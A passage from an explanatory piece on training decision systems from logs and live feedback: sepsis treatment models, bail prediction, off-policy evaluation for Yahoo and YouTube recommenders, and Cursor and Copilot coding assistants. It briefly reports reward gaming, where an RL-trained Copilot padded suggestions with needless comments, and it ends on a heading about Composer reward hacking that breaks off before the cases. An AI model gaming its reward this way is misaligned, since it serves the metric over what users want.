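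Russell Jeter and colleagues made some of these criticisms of the AI Clinician itself in 2019. They reported that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors, and argued that the bias behind this result also favoured the AI Clinician. They also objected to its advice to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) pointed out that their system recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, so it cannot simply be favouring patients who needed no drugs. This answers that charge well, but the matching patients could still be healthier in some other way. Komorowski and colleagues also noted that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments,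 so the new results did not show that the original ones were irreproducible. The two groups agreed on the main practical question. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device and needed prospective tests, in which researchers follow new patients.

### When the doctor knows more than the record

A larger dataset would help with the shortage of matching patients, but not if doctors chose treatments for reasons that nobody recorded. Suppose doctors can tell severe cases from mild ones, and treat most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

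| Patients | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 36 of 90 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Mild | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| All | 37 of 100 (37%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

Treatment lowers the death rate among both severe and milder cases. Yet treated patients die more often overall than untreated patients, because 90% of the treated patients were severe cases. Severity affects both who gets the treatment and who dies, which statisticians call confounding.

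If the record includes severity, a program can compare treated and untreated patients of the same severity, and will learn to treat everyone. Without severity, the program has only the bottom row to learn from, and will learn to treat nobody. Treating nobody would raise deaths among these 200 patients from 61 to 80, whereas treating everyone would reduce them to 50.

Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can prove that a dataset contains every such factor, so researchers have to ask doctors what they look at when they decide. A system that acts has an advantage here if it chooses treatments using only recorded information, because severity can then influence its choices only through what is in the record. The system would still have to try both options on similar patients, and somebody would have to allow that.

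### Later studies of sepsis treatment

Most researchers have continued to work from records. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare. The researchers in 45 of these studies evaluated their models only on historical data. Three studies included a prospective trial in people, for diabetes, Parkinson's disease and incontinence.

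Frost and colleagues also found a problem with dividing records into blocks of time, which most of the 50 studies did. Researchers often pair the dose in each block with the average measurements from the previous block. If a patient's blood sugar rises and a nurse increases the insulin a few minutes later, both events may fall in the same block, and the insulin increase will appear to come first. In real intensive care records, this reversal affected more than 70% of such pairs.

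They then trained programs on records from simulated diabetes patients and let the programs treat other simulated patients. When the records were grouped into four-hour blocks, as in the AI Clinician, every program did worse than the policy that had produced the data. Estimates from the historical data had predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than those the programs achieved. When the records kept the natural timing of decisions, two of the three methods improved on the original policy, and the estimates for those two were reasonably accurate. Offline learning could therefore work when the records preserved that timing, but the simulation was much simpler than a real hospital, and no treatment in it depended on reasons missing from the record.

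*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) examined a narrower decision. The patients were already receiving one vasopressor, norepinephrine, and the program decided each hour whether to add a second, vasopressin. It learned from 3,608 patients in California, and the researchers tested its rule on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, and doctors started it in 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctors' actions agreed with the rule.

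The evidence from this study is stronger because it covered several hospital systems and a simpler choice than the AI Clinician's 25 combinations of doses. But the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. They also calculated that, to explain the whole association, a hidden factor would need to be linked to both agreement with the rule and death by a factor of about 1.46 each. A doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient could plausibly be that informative. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing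 for Septic Shock*, the researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings.

A model can also do well on average but give poor advice in difficult cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated another sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. The model's recommendations scored better than the doctors' decisions overall, but the advantage was significantly smaller, and may have disappeared, in patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems.

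They then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult written cases and had experts rate every possible treatment. Physicians without advice chose one of the best treatments 47.1% of the time, and those who saw a single recommendation chose one 56.3% of the time, though the difference could be due to chance. Always following the recommendation would have resulted in one of the best treatments only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, many physicians chose a dose that was close to the recommended one but often better. Their judgement clearly improved on the recommendations, which is a reason to keep them in charge. It also makes their decisions harder to learn from, because in real use the record might not show why they changed the dose.

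The AI Clinician has moved slowly towards bedside use. Imperial College London registered *AI Clinician XP2*, a study of the system running in real time, which it planned to complete between February and June 2023. Veeva's listing of the trial gives a target of 64 participants, including both patients and doctors who would evaluate the system. Veeva also lists another Imperial study, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, as enrolling. Both studies are observational, so they cannot establish whether following the system's advice saves lives.

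None of this work has given its developers much exclusive data. Any researcher who completes the access process can use the Boston records, and by March 2019 more than a dozen preprints had used the AI Clinician's sepsis dataset.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

The sepsis records include an outcome for every patient, but only for the treatment they received. Bail records lack even that for many defendants. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. If the judge releases the defendant, the court later learns whether they came back. A defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date, so the record cannot show whether the judge was right to keep them there.

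A program that learns only from released defendants may misjudge those who were jailed. Suppose that judges release young men with a certain criminal record only when their families come to court to support them. In the program's data, released men with this record usually return to court, so it recommends releasing all such men. But the data don't include whether a man's family came, and the men who came alone may be much more likely to disappear.

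Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues partially solved this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used about 750,000 cases from New York City, where judges could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Their program predicted that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Some judges were much more lenient than others, although the court's schedule assigned them broadly similar defendants.

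Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those fail to appear. Stricter judges release 80, and 14 fail to appear. The researchers can take the 90 people whom the lenient judges released and use the program to pick the 10 with the highest predicted risk, treating them as if they had been jailed. If 8 of those 10 failed to appear, 10 failures remain among the other 80, compared with 14 for the stricter judges. The researchers know the outcome for all 90, so they do not have to guess what anyone the judges jailed would have done.

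When Kleinberg and colleagues did this with the real cases, they found that the program could match the results of the second most lenient fifth of judges while jailing just under half as many additional people. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

Their best-known estimates are that the program could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. Both figures require the program to release some people whom judges jailed. The researchers assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records, then checked how much the gains would shrink if they were riskier. The comparison between lenient and strict judges avoids this assumption, but it can only test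 jailing more people. It also tests the program in combination with the lenient judges, who had already jailed some defendants for their own reasons.

Later researchers questioned whether a gap between judges and a program proves that the judges made mistakes. A judge may know something that the record omits, or may care about other things, such as what jail would do to a defendant's family. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Ashesh Rambachan set out the assumptions needed to tell these explanations apart. He applied his test to New York and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. This supports the original finding for some judges, but it doesn't show that the program is better than judges in general.

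Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who already received a program's recommendations, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). When judges overrode the program, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and the other 10% did better. At least some judges therefore seem to use valuable information that the program lacks. The researchers could learn this without giving the program control, but only because many judges had made different decisions about similar people.

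### Trials that allow learning under human approval

A randomized trial removes hidden confounding by assigning treatment at random. In the sepsis example, suppose that half of the severe patients and half of the mild ones are assigned to treatment. Of the 100 treated patients, 20 severe and 5 mild ones would die on average, or 25%. Of the 100 untreated patients, 30 severe and 10 mild ones would die, or 40%. The comparison shows the treatment's benefit even though nobody recorded severity. An ethics committee approves the plan in advance, patients or their families normally give consent, and an independent board can stop the trial if one treatment proves harmful.

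Researchers can also randomize the advice and leave the decision to a person. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw computed risk scores for a randomly chosen set of defendants. Seeing the score had little overall effect on the judges' decisions. A hospital could test the AI Clinician by showing doctors its recommendations for randomly chosen patients and comparing survival rates between those patients and the rest. Doctors could reject any recommended dose, and the comparison would still be fair as long as the researchers counted every patient in the group they were originally assigned to.

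As results arrive in an adaptive trial, new patients can become more likely to receive a treatment that seems to be working better, and researchers can drop treatments that fail. REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care, has used this approach for severe pneumonia and Covid-19. In 2021 its researchers reported that 27% of critically ill Covid-19 patients died in hospital after receiving one of two drugs that block an inflammatory signal, compared with 36% of those who received neither. The trial used the results of its own assignments to guide later ones, within rules that people had approved.

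Trials are slow, however, because they need many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 30% to 25%, researchers need about 1,250 patients in each of two groups. The AI Clinician has 750 patient states and 25 dose combinations, and no trial could test all 18,750 pairs separately. A trial can test the whole policy, or a few of the choices where the policy differs most from doctors. Historical records can still help researchers decide which of these to test first.

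Systems can learn faster when each decision carries less risk. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical trials of health apps in which a program decides whether to send a prompt to someone's phone, observes the response and adjusts its later choices. These programs are acting systems because nobody approves each prompt, though people review the data between deployments and decide what to change. The program still cannot experiment freely, because users may delete the app if they receive too many badly timed prompts.

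## News recommendation: logs that record how each choice was made

A badly chosen news article wastes a few seconds of a reader's time, so a website can experiment much more freely than a hospital or a court. When a program picks articles partly at random, it can also log the probability of each pick, which doctors and judges don't do for their decisions. Developers can use those probabilities to estimate how a different policy would have done.

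A news recommender is an advisory system, because the reader decides what to read. But it can display an article without anyone's approval, and the log records whether the reader clicked. The recommender therefore collects data on the results of its own advice.

### Choosing a story for Yahoo's front page

In 2009 the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page highlighted one story from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treated the choice of story as a *contextual bandit*, a bandit problem in which the learner receives some information about the situation before it chooses. Each visit has three steps.

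1. The program receives features of the reader, such as age group, location and past reading, and features of the available articles.

2. It picks one article to highlight.

3. It receives a reward of 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise, and updates its estimates.

As in any bandit problem, the program gets feedback only on the choice it made. If it always picks the article with the best record so far, it may overlook a better one that did poorly early on by chance. If it tries other articles too often, it wastes visits on weak ones. It also has to keep exploring, because new stories constantly arrive and old ones lose their appeal.

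The simplest approach, called ε-greedy, picks a random article in a fraction ε of visits and the current favourite in the rest. A more careful approach picks the article with the highest value of

estimated click rate + α × uncertainty of the estimate,

where α controls the amount of exploration. Suppose that α is 1, article A has an estimated click rate of 5% with an uncertainty of 0.5 points, and article B has 4.5% with an uncertainty of 1.5 points. The program picks B, because 6.0 is more than 5.5. If readers ignore B, its estimate and its uncertainty both fall, and the program goes back to A. Li and colleagues' version, LinUCB, calculates both quantities from the reader's features, so one reader's click also affects the estimates for similar readers.

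They compared the methods on about 36 million visits from one week in May 2009. The table gives click rates relative to picking articles at random, which scores 1. "Separate" methods learn about each article by itself, and "shared" methods also use clicks on one article to predict clicks on similar ones.

| Method | Learning from all the data | Learning from 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ignoring the reader | 1.60 | 1.23 |
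| ε-greedy with reader features, separate | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| LinUCB, separate | 1.80 | 1.38 |
| ε-greedy with reader features, shared | 1.74 | 1.34 |
| LinUCB, shared | 1.73 | 1.48 |

With all the data, the best version of LinUCB gained 12.5% over the simple method that ignored the reader. Most of that gain came from using information about readers, since ε-greedy gained 10.8% with the same information. Careful exploration mattered more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, the shared versions of LinUCB and ε-greedy gained 20.1% and 8.8%, respectively.

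### Replaying a log of random choices

Li and colleagues obtained these results without showing any of the programs' choices to readers. Yahoo had already shown randomly chosen articles to some visitors, and the researchers "replayed" that log. For each visit, they ran the new program to see which article it would pick. If its pick matched the article in the log, they kept the visit and gave the program the result; otherwise they discarded the visit. When each logged article was chosen from K articles with equal probability, one visit in K matches on average, whatever the new program picks. The matching visits are therefore a fair sample of all visits, unlike the sepsis patients whose treatment happened to match a new policy.

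A second paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), checked the method against live results. It used about 40 million visits from ten days in November 2009 for which the article shown was chosen at random. About 20 articles were available at a time, so a replay would keep about two million visits. During the same ten days, Yahoo served other readers the article with the highest estimated click rate, updating its choice every five minutes. The replay's estimate of this policy's click rate was very close to the live figure on every day. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of matching visits, as the theory predicts.

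Replay is less reliable for a program that is still learning. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) notes that a news story stays active for a few hours to two days, and that its click rate falls over that time. If a replay discards 19 visits in 20, the program has far fewer chances to learn about a story before it disappears. A longer log doesn't help, because the extra visits involve different stories. The 2014 paper suggests that this is probably why a program that ignored information about readers won a public contest that used replay on Yahoo data. LinUCB's 12.5% gain is therefore only an estimate of what it would achieve on the live site.

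### Reweighting the log

Replay in its simplest form needs a log in which every article was equally likely. A more general method, importance weighting, works with unequal probabilities as long as the log includes them. Let μ(a|x) be the probability that the old policy showed article a to a reader with features x, and let π(a|x) be the probability that the new policy would. With n visits and a reward r from each, the estimated average reward of the new policy is

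(1/n) Σ r × π(a|x) / μ(a|x).

This works because, for any one reader, the old policy shows article a with probability μ, and the formula multiplies the reward r by π/μ. On average, article a contributes μ × (π/μ) × r = π × r, which is what it would contribute under the new policy.

Suppose a site records 10,000 visits and shows article 2 at random in 10% of them. Those 1,000 visits produce 50 clicks. A new policy that always shows article 2 has a π of 1 for that article, so each click on it is weighted by 1/0.1, or 10, and visits that showed other articles count as zero. The estimated click rate is 50 × 10 / 10,000, or 5%. Only the 1,000 visits that showed article 2 provide information about this policy, so the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points.

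The same log can test other policies. If article 1 also appeared in 10% of visits and got 30 clicks, a policy that showed each of the two articles half the time would have weights of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Its estimated click rate is (50 + 30) × 5 / 10,000, or 4%.

Reweighting can also remove a bias in the old policy's choices. Suppose that half of 10,000 visitors are sports fans, and that the old policy shows a sports story to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others. Fans click on it 10% of the time and others 2% of the time. The log then contains 450 clicks from 4,500 fans and 10 clicks from 500 others, a click rate of 9.2%. But if the site showed the story to everyone, the rate would be only 6%. Reweighting gives the right answer:

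(450/0.9 + 10/0.1) / 10,000 = 6%.

This calculation uses the recorded probabilities but doesn't need to know which visitors were fans.

### Why human decisions are harder to reweight

If nobody recorded the probabilities, developers have to estimate them. In the sports example, the site showed the story in half of all visits. If the log contains neither the probabilities nor any sign of who was a fan, the best available estimate is 50% for everybody. The formula then gives (460/0.5)/10,000, or 9.2%, which is biased again.

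Ordinary records of human decisions have this problem. A doctor does not record that she had a 30% chance of giving a drug, and there may be no meaningful figure to record. Researchers can estimate how often doctors treat similar patients, but hidden confounding, as in the sepsis example, would still bias the result.

Some options may also have had no chance of being chosen. If editors never put gardening stories on the front page, weighting the data can't show how many people would have clicked on one. Researchers must either assume that each option had some chance in every kind of case, or use a model to estimate the missing results from other cases. A website can avoid these problems by choosing stories at random some of the time and recording the odds.

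### Long sequences of choices

Yahoo could treat each visit as a separate decision. When one choice affects the next, as in a course of treatment, a whole logged sequence has to match the new policy's choices, and its weight is the product of the weights for each step. Suppose the new policy always makes one particular choice at each of ten steps, and the old policy made each of those choices with a probability of 10%. Only one logged sequence in ten billion will match, and it will have a weight of ten billion.

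Even modest differences between policies add up over a sequence of choices. Suppose the old policy chose between two options with equal probability, and the new one chooses the first 80% of the time. By a common rule of thumb, 10,000 logged sequences of ten choices are then about as informative as 460 sequences from the new policy. If each sequence has 30 choices, the 10,000 logged sequences are about as informative as one from the new policy.

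*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of sequences needed can grow as fast as 2 to the power of the number of steps, even with a popular variant that accepts some bias to reduce noise. The 2018 paper avoids this growth in some cases by comparing how often each policy reaches each situation, instead of multiplying weights along the whole sequence, but those frequencies are also difficult to estimate. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes conditions under which other methods avoid the exponential growth.

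Researchers can also combine the weights with a model that predicts how people will respond. The model predicts the results of the new policy, and the weighted log corrects the model's errors. The estimate is unbiased if either the model or the logging probabilities are right. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) used this method for music recommendations in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*. By this estimate, their policy earned more reward per session than programs that only predicted the next track. But they had to estimate the logging probabilities, and they did not test the policy on live listeners.

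### YouTube trains on reweighted logs

Developers can also use the weights to train a policy. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a program trained this way at YouTube. It was one of several that picked candidates from millions of videos for a separate program to rank. It learned from logs of earlier recommendations, with rewards based on what viewers did over the following 4 to 10 hours.

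A small simulation shows why weights matter in training. Ten items are worth 1 to 10 points, and the old policy favours the worst ones, choosing item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without weights, the new policy learns to choose each item in proportion to its value times how often the old policy chose it. It therefore chooses item 10, the best, only 4.5% of the time, the same as item 1. With weights, the new policy learns to choose item 10 every time.

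YouTube could not record the real probabilities because the logs came from several recommenders, some outside the team's control and some with no randomness. Chen and colleagues trained part of the network to estimate how often the mixture of recommenders would pick each video. They also ignored the effect of each choice on later situations and capped every weight at e³, or about 20. Both shortcuts add some bias but prevent a few rare events from dominating training.

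They tested each change on live viewers.

- More varied data. They replaced the data from 5% of users with data from users whose recommendations were partly random. Training on this data raised viewing time by 0.07%. Completely random recommendations would have been unacceptable to users, so the program sampled from videos it already rated fairly highly.

- Standard weights. Videos outside the old model's top choices made up almost three times as large a share of the new model's picks. Viewers watched 0.53% more videos, but there was no significant change in viewing time.

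- Weights for a full page. Standard weights push the policy towards a single best video, although YouTube shows many at once. Chen and colleagues changed the training to consider the chance that a video appears at least once in 16 picks. A video with a 10% chance per pick already has an 81% chance of appearing, so there is little to gain from raising it further, and other videos get more room. Viewing time rose by 0.85%, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%.

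- A looser cap. Raising the cap from about 20 to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%, perhaps because the policy learned too much from a few lucky recommendations.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the gain small but real. The results come from live experiments, which are much better evidence than estimates from a log, but they are weaker evidence that viewers were more satisfied. Chen and colleagues took the increase in videos viewed as a sign of greater enjoyment, but the next change increased viewing time and reduced the number of videos viewed.

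### How recommendations shape later data

Once YouTube adopted a new version of its recommender, that version produced most of the data for training the next one. The recommender was therefore learning from its own experience, but this kind of data has its own bias. If the recommender shows a video often, the video tends to collect many views, and a program that ignores how often it was shown will recommend it even more. Chen and colleagues call this a "rich get richer" effect, and their weights reduced it.

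The effect can spread from the data to people's habits. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) argues that repeatedly training a recommender on its own results makes users behave more alike, and that users who benefit least from the recommendations tend to converge most. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated online shopping with Amazon data and found a more mixed pattern. Individual shoppers bought a wider variety of things, but purchases across all shoppers became less varied, and demand concentrated on a few popular products.

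The feedback loop isn't always the reason users' experiences become more alike. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) reports that correcting for past recommendations made users' experiences less alike in settings where the loop had made them more alike. In another setting, a recommender that learned from randomly chosen items made them more alike than the uncorrected recommender did.

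### Assistants that learn from shoppers

Clicks show which suggestions people liked enough to look at, but not what was wrong with the others. Conversational shopping assistants can collect more informative feedback. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in two stages on logs from an assistant on the Chinese shopping site JD.com.

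First, the model ranked products for about 6,300 past sessions that had ended in a purchase, and earned more reward for placing the purchased product higher. It then learned from shoppers' replies, such as a complaint that a suggested product would not arrive in time. A copy of the model received the shopper's reply and used it to assess each word of a new answer to the earlier request. The original model learned to match these assessments without seeing the reply.

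The model ranked the purchased product first in 42.1% of test sessions, up from 26.8%. Another language model judged that about 60% of answers dealt with the shopper's later complaint or request, up from about 55%. Training the model to copy good answers from the logs raised the first figure only to 28.7% and reduced the second to 41%, perhaps partly because the logs did not include the assistant's reasoning.

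These tests used past sessions, and the ranking score gives no credit for a product the shopper never bought but would have preferred. Live trials avoid this problem. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-month trial on the home page of a large shopping platform. Shoppers could type what they did or did not want, and the system recorded these preferences and used them to choose the next set of products. About 57% of the commands were negative, which ordinary clicks would have captured poorly. Compared with the usual page, the value of sales rose by 1.40% and additions to shopping carts by 1.28%, while negative feedback became 0.71% less frequent. The trial tested the whole feature, so some of the gain may have come from giving shoppers more control and not from anything the system learned.

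## Code editors: learning from users who accept, reject or keep the work

Programmers give AI tools unusually detailed feedback just by working. They accept, ignore or rewrite a suggested line, or delete it an hour later, and the editor can record each step. The code editor Cursor has two systems that learn from this feedback. The advisory system, Tab, suggests the next edit, which takes effect only if the programmer presses the Tab key. The acting system, Composer, reads files, changes code and runs commands while a person directs the task and judges the results.

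SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor published its main results on live feedback before the sale.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions interrupt people's work, and often nobody could predict the next edit from the code alone, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing.

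One way to avoid showing bad suggestions is to use a separate filter, which GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, had in its assistant Copilot in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained its Tab model to avoid making bad suggestions, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025).

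In a simplified version of their method, the model earns a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, so the model does better by showing it. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. At 25%, showing the suggestion and showing nothing earn the same average reward, and the developers can move this threshold by changing the rewards. Cursor's actual reward also depended on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model could jump to other places in the code and suggest more edits there.

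### The policy gradient

Cursor trained Tab with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of the model's actions directly, without first estimating the value of each one. If J is the average reward and θ stands for the model's weights, the method changes the weights in the direction

∇J(θ) = average of [∇ log π(a|s, θ) × R(s, a)].

Here s is the situation, a is the action the model took, π is the probability it gave that action, and R is the reward. The term ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. A positive reward moves the weights that way, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

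Suppose a single number controls how often the model shows a certain kind of suggestion, and the model currently shows it half the time. With the usual S-shaped link between the number and the probability, each acceptance raises the number by 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375, and each rejection lowers it by 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. Training then scales these changes to keep each step small. If users accept four of ten suggestions, the total before scaling is 4 × 0.375 − 6 × 0.125, or +0.75, so the model will show this kind more often. If they accept only one, the total is −0.75, so the model will show it less often.

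As in the bandit problem, this works only if the model chooses partly at random. The method also needs on-policy data, meaning reactions to the current model's own suggestions, because the formula averages over the actions that model chooses. Once the weights change, the old records contain reactions to suggestions the new model may no longer make, and no reactions to the suggestions it has started making. YouTube dealt with this mismatch by reweighting old logs. Cursor instead released each new version to users and collected fresh reactions, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours. At Tab's average rate of use, each cycle would include roughly 25 to 33 million requests, though many of them would not have led to a visible suggestion.

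Tab's reward comes from users having to approve each edit. If the edits took effect automatically, Cursor would need another way to tell whether the user wanted each one.

However, the signal is crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source reproduction of the method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes other edits or does not press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who thinks about a suggestion for longer than that is therefore recorded as rejecting it. The reproduction also shows that rivals can copy the method, although they would need their own users to supply the feedback.

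### What a higher accept rate means

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250. On the same work, the new one would make 790, and users would accept 32% of them, or about 253. Users would accept about as many suggestions as before but see 537 unwanted ones instead of 750.

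Cursor could have achieved almost the same result by withholding 21% of its suggestions and leaving the rest unchanged, if users would have rejected all the withheld ones. The accept rate would then have risen by 27%. The figures therefore show that Tab became much better at judging when to make a suggestion, but not that it became better at writing code.

GitHub had already found that a high acceptance rate can be misleading. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the Copilot team originally optimised for acceptance, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suppose users accept a closing bracket 90% of the time and a 60-character line 30% of the time. The bracket has the higher acceptance rate, but it saves an average of 0.9 keystrokes per suggestion, while the line saves 18.

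The team added other measures, including the number of characters that users accept and then leave in their code. A later model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version trained by reinforcement learning made its suggestions longer by padding the code with comments, so the team added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

### Learning from recorded edits

GitHub also built a direct rival to Tab, called next edit suggestions, without using live reactions as rewards. Its developers first trained a model on pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. That model performed worse than an ordinary language model. It tended not to edit unfinished code and often did nothing. Pull requests don't record the order of edits or abandoned attempts, and they contain almost no examples of when to leave the code alone.

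The developers then recorded volunteers inside the company editing code. A small, carefully selected set of these recordings produced better models than a larger, less selective one. Later they added reinforcement learning, with a large language model grading each suggestion. GitHub reported in November 2025 that they compared each new version with the existing one in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. The table shows the results beside Tab's. The last column multiplies the first two changes together, assuming each version received the same number of requests.

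| Update in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The table shows that a company can make an adviser more selective without training it on users' live reactions. Recordings of people at work were enough once they included the hesitations and false starts. GitHub still depended on live use to choose between models, and none of the nearly thirty candidates it tested over the summer was good enough to replace the May version. The table cannot show which method is better, because the products had different users and starting points.

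*Echo* describes a third approach, which the Chinese company Tencent used in its coding assistant, CodeBuddy. The developers trained the model to produce the code that users eventually kept, instead of rewarding accepted suggestions.

1. When the assistant receives a request, the system notes the code immediately before and after the cursor.

2. It follows the gap between them as the user works, whether the user accepts suggestions or types everything by hand.

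3. When the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system takes whatever now fills the gap.

4. A language model trims this to the short piece that would have been useful at the time of the request, and further checks remove faulty or unsafe code.

5. The assistant's model learns to produce that piece from the original surroundings.

This is imitation learning, but people keep producing new examples as they use the assistant. Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent's cloud staff rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of code written by the AI also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so acceptance didn't rise just because the assistant made fewer suggestions. Part of the gain depended on the developers' continued refinement of their filters as well as on the data.

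Tab learns from a rejection that a suggestion was unwanted, while Tencent's model learns from the final code what the user wanted instead. The final code can also be misleading, because programmers sometimes keep a quick fix that they know is poor. The developers expect this problem to grow as the model improves, because it will more often be able to write better code than the compromises users keep.

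### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is trained mainly in simulated coding environments. These are easier to make realistic than robotics simulations, because a simulated computer can run the same commands as a real one. The person who gives the instructions and reacts to the work is much harder to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor added training on real users' reactions, in a cycle of about five hours.

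1. Users work with the current version, producing billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes).

2. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards.

3. Training adjusts the model's weights.

4. The new version takes a set of automatic tests, and Cursor releases it if there is no significant decline.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. The rewards are still so noisy that each update needs a large batch. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

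In A/B tests of Composer 1.5 reported in March 2026, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and they waited 10.3% less time for a response. The faster responses may themselves have pleased users.

The gap between Composer's 2.28% and Tab's 28% doesn't show that the adviser learned more. Tab could raise its accept rate by making fewer suggestions, but users expect a response when they give Composer a task. Tab's figure reflects whether users liked a suggestion at first sight, while Composer's reflects whether an edit stayed in the code through at least some further work. Composer had also learned a great deal in simulation before live training began.

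Cursor did not publish the underlying rates either. If users had kept 40% of Composer's edits, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring the share to 40.9%, a small change. If they had kept 90%, the same rise would bring it to 92.1% and cut the share they did not keep by a fifth.

The contribution of live feedback is harder to isolate in later versions of Composer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2 and 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released for anyone to use. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive's estimate that the Kimi model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2. Rivals can start from the same model, but they still have to do the remaining training.

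Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a newer model that Cursor and SpaceX's AI division trained together on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how programmers and agents work together. Cursor judged the model on benchmarks, but left out its own because the training data had accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage. Cursor did not judge the model by changes in how often users kept its edits, so the March results for Composer 1.5 appear to be the latest direct test of what live feedback adds.

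### Reward hacking in live use

Live training gave Composer chances to hack the reward at every stage between a user's reaction and the final reward. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

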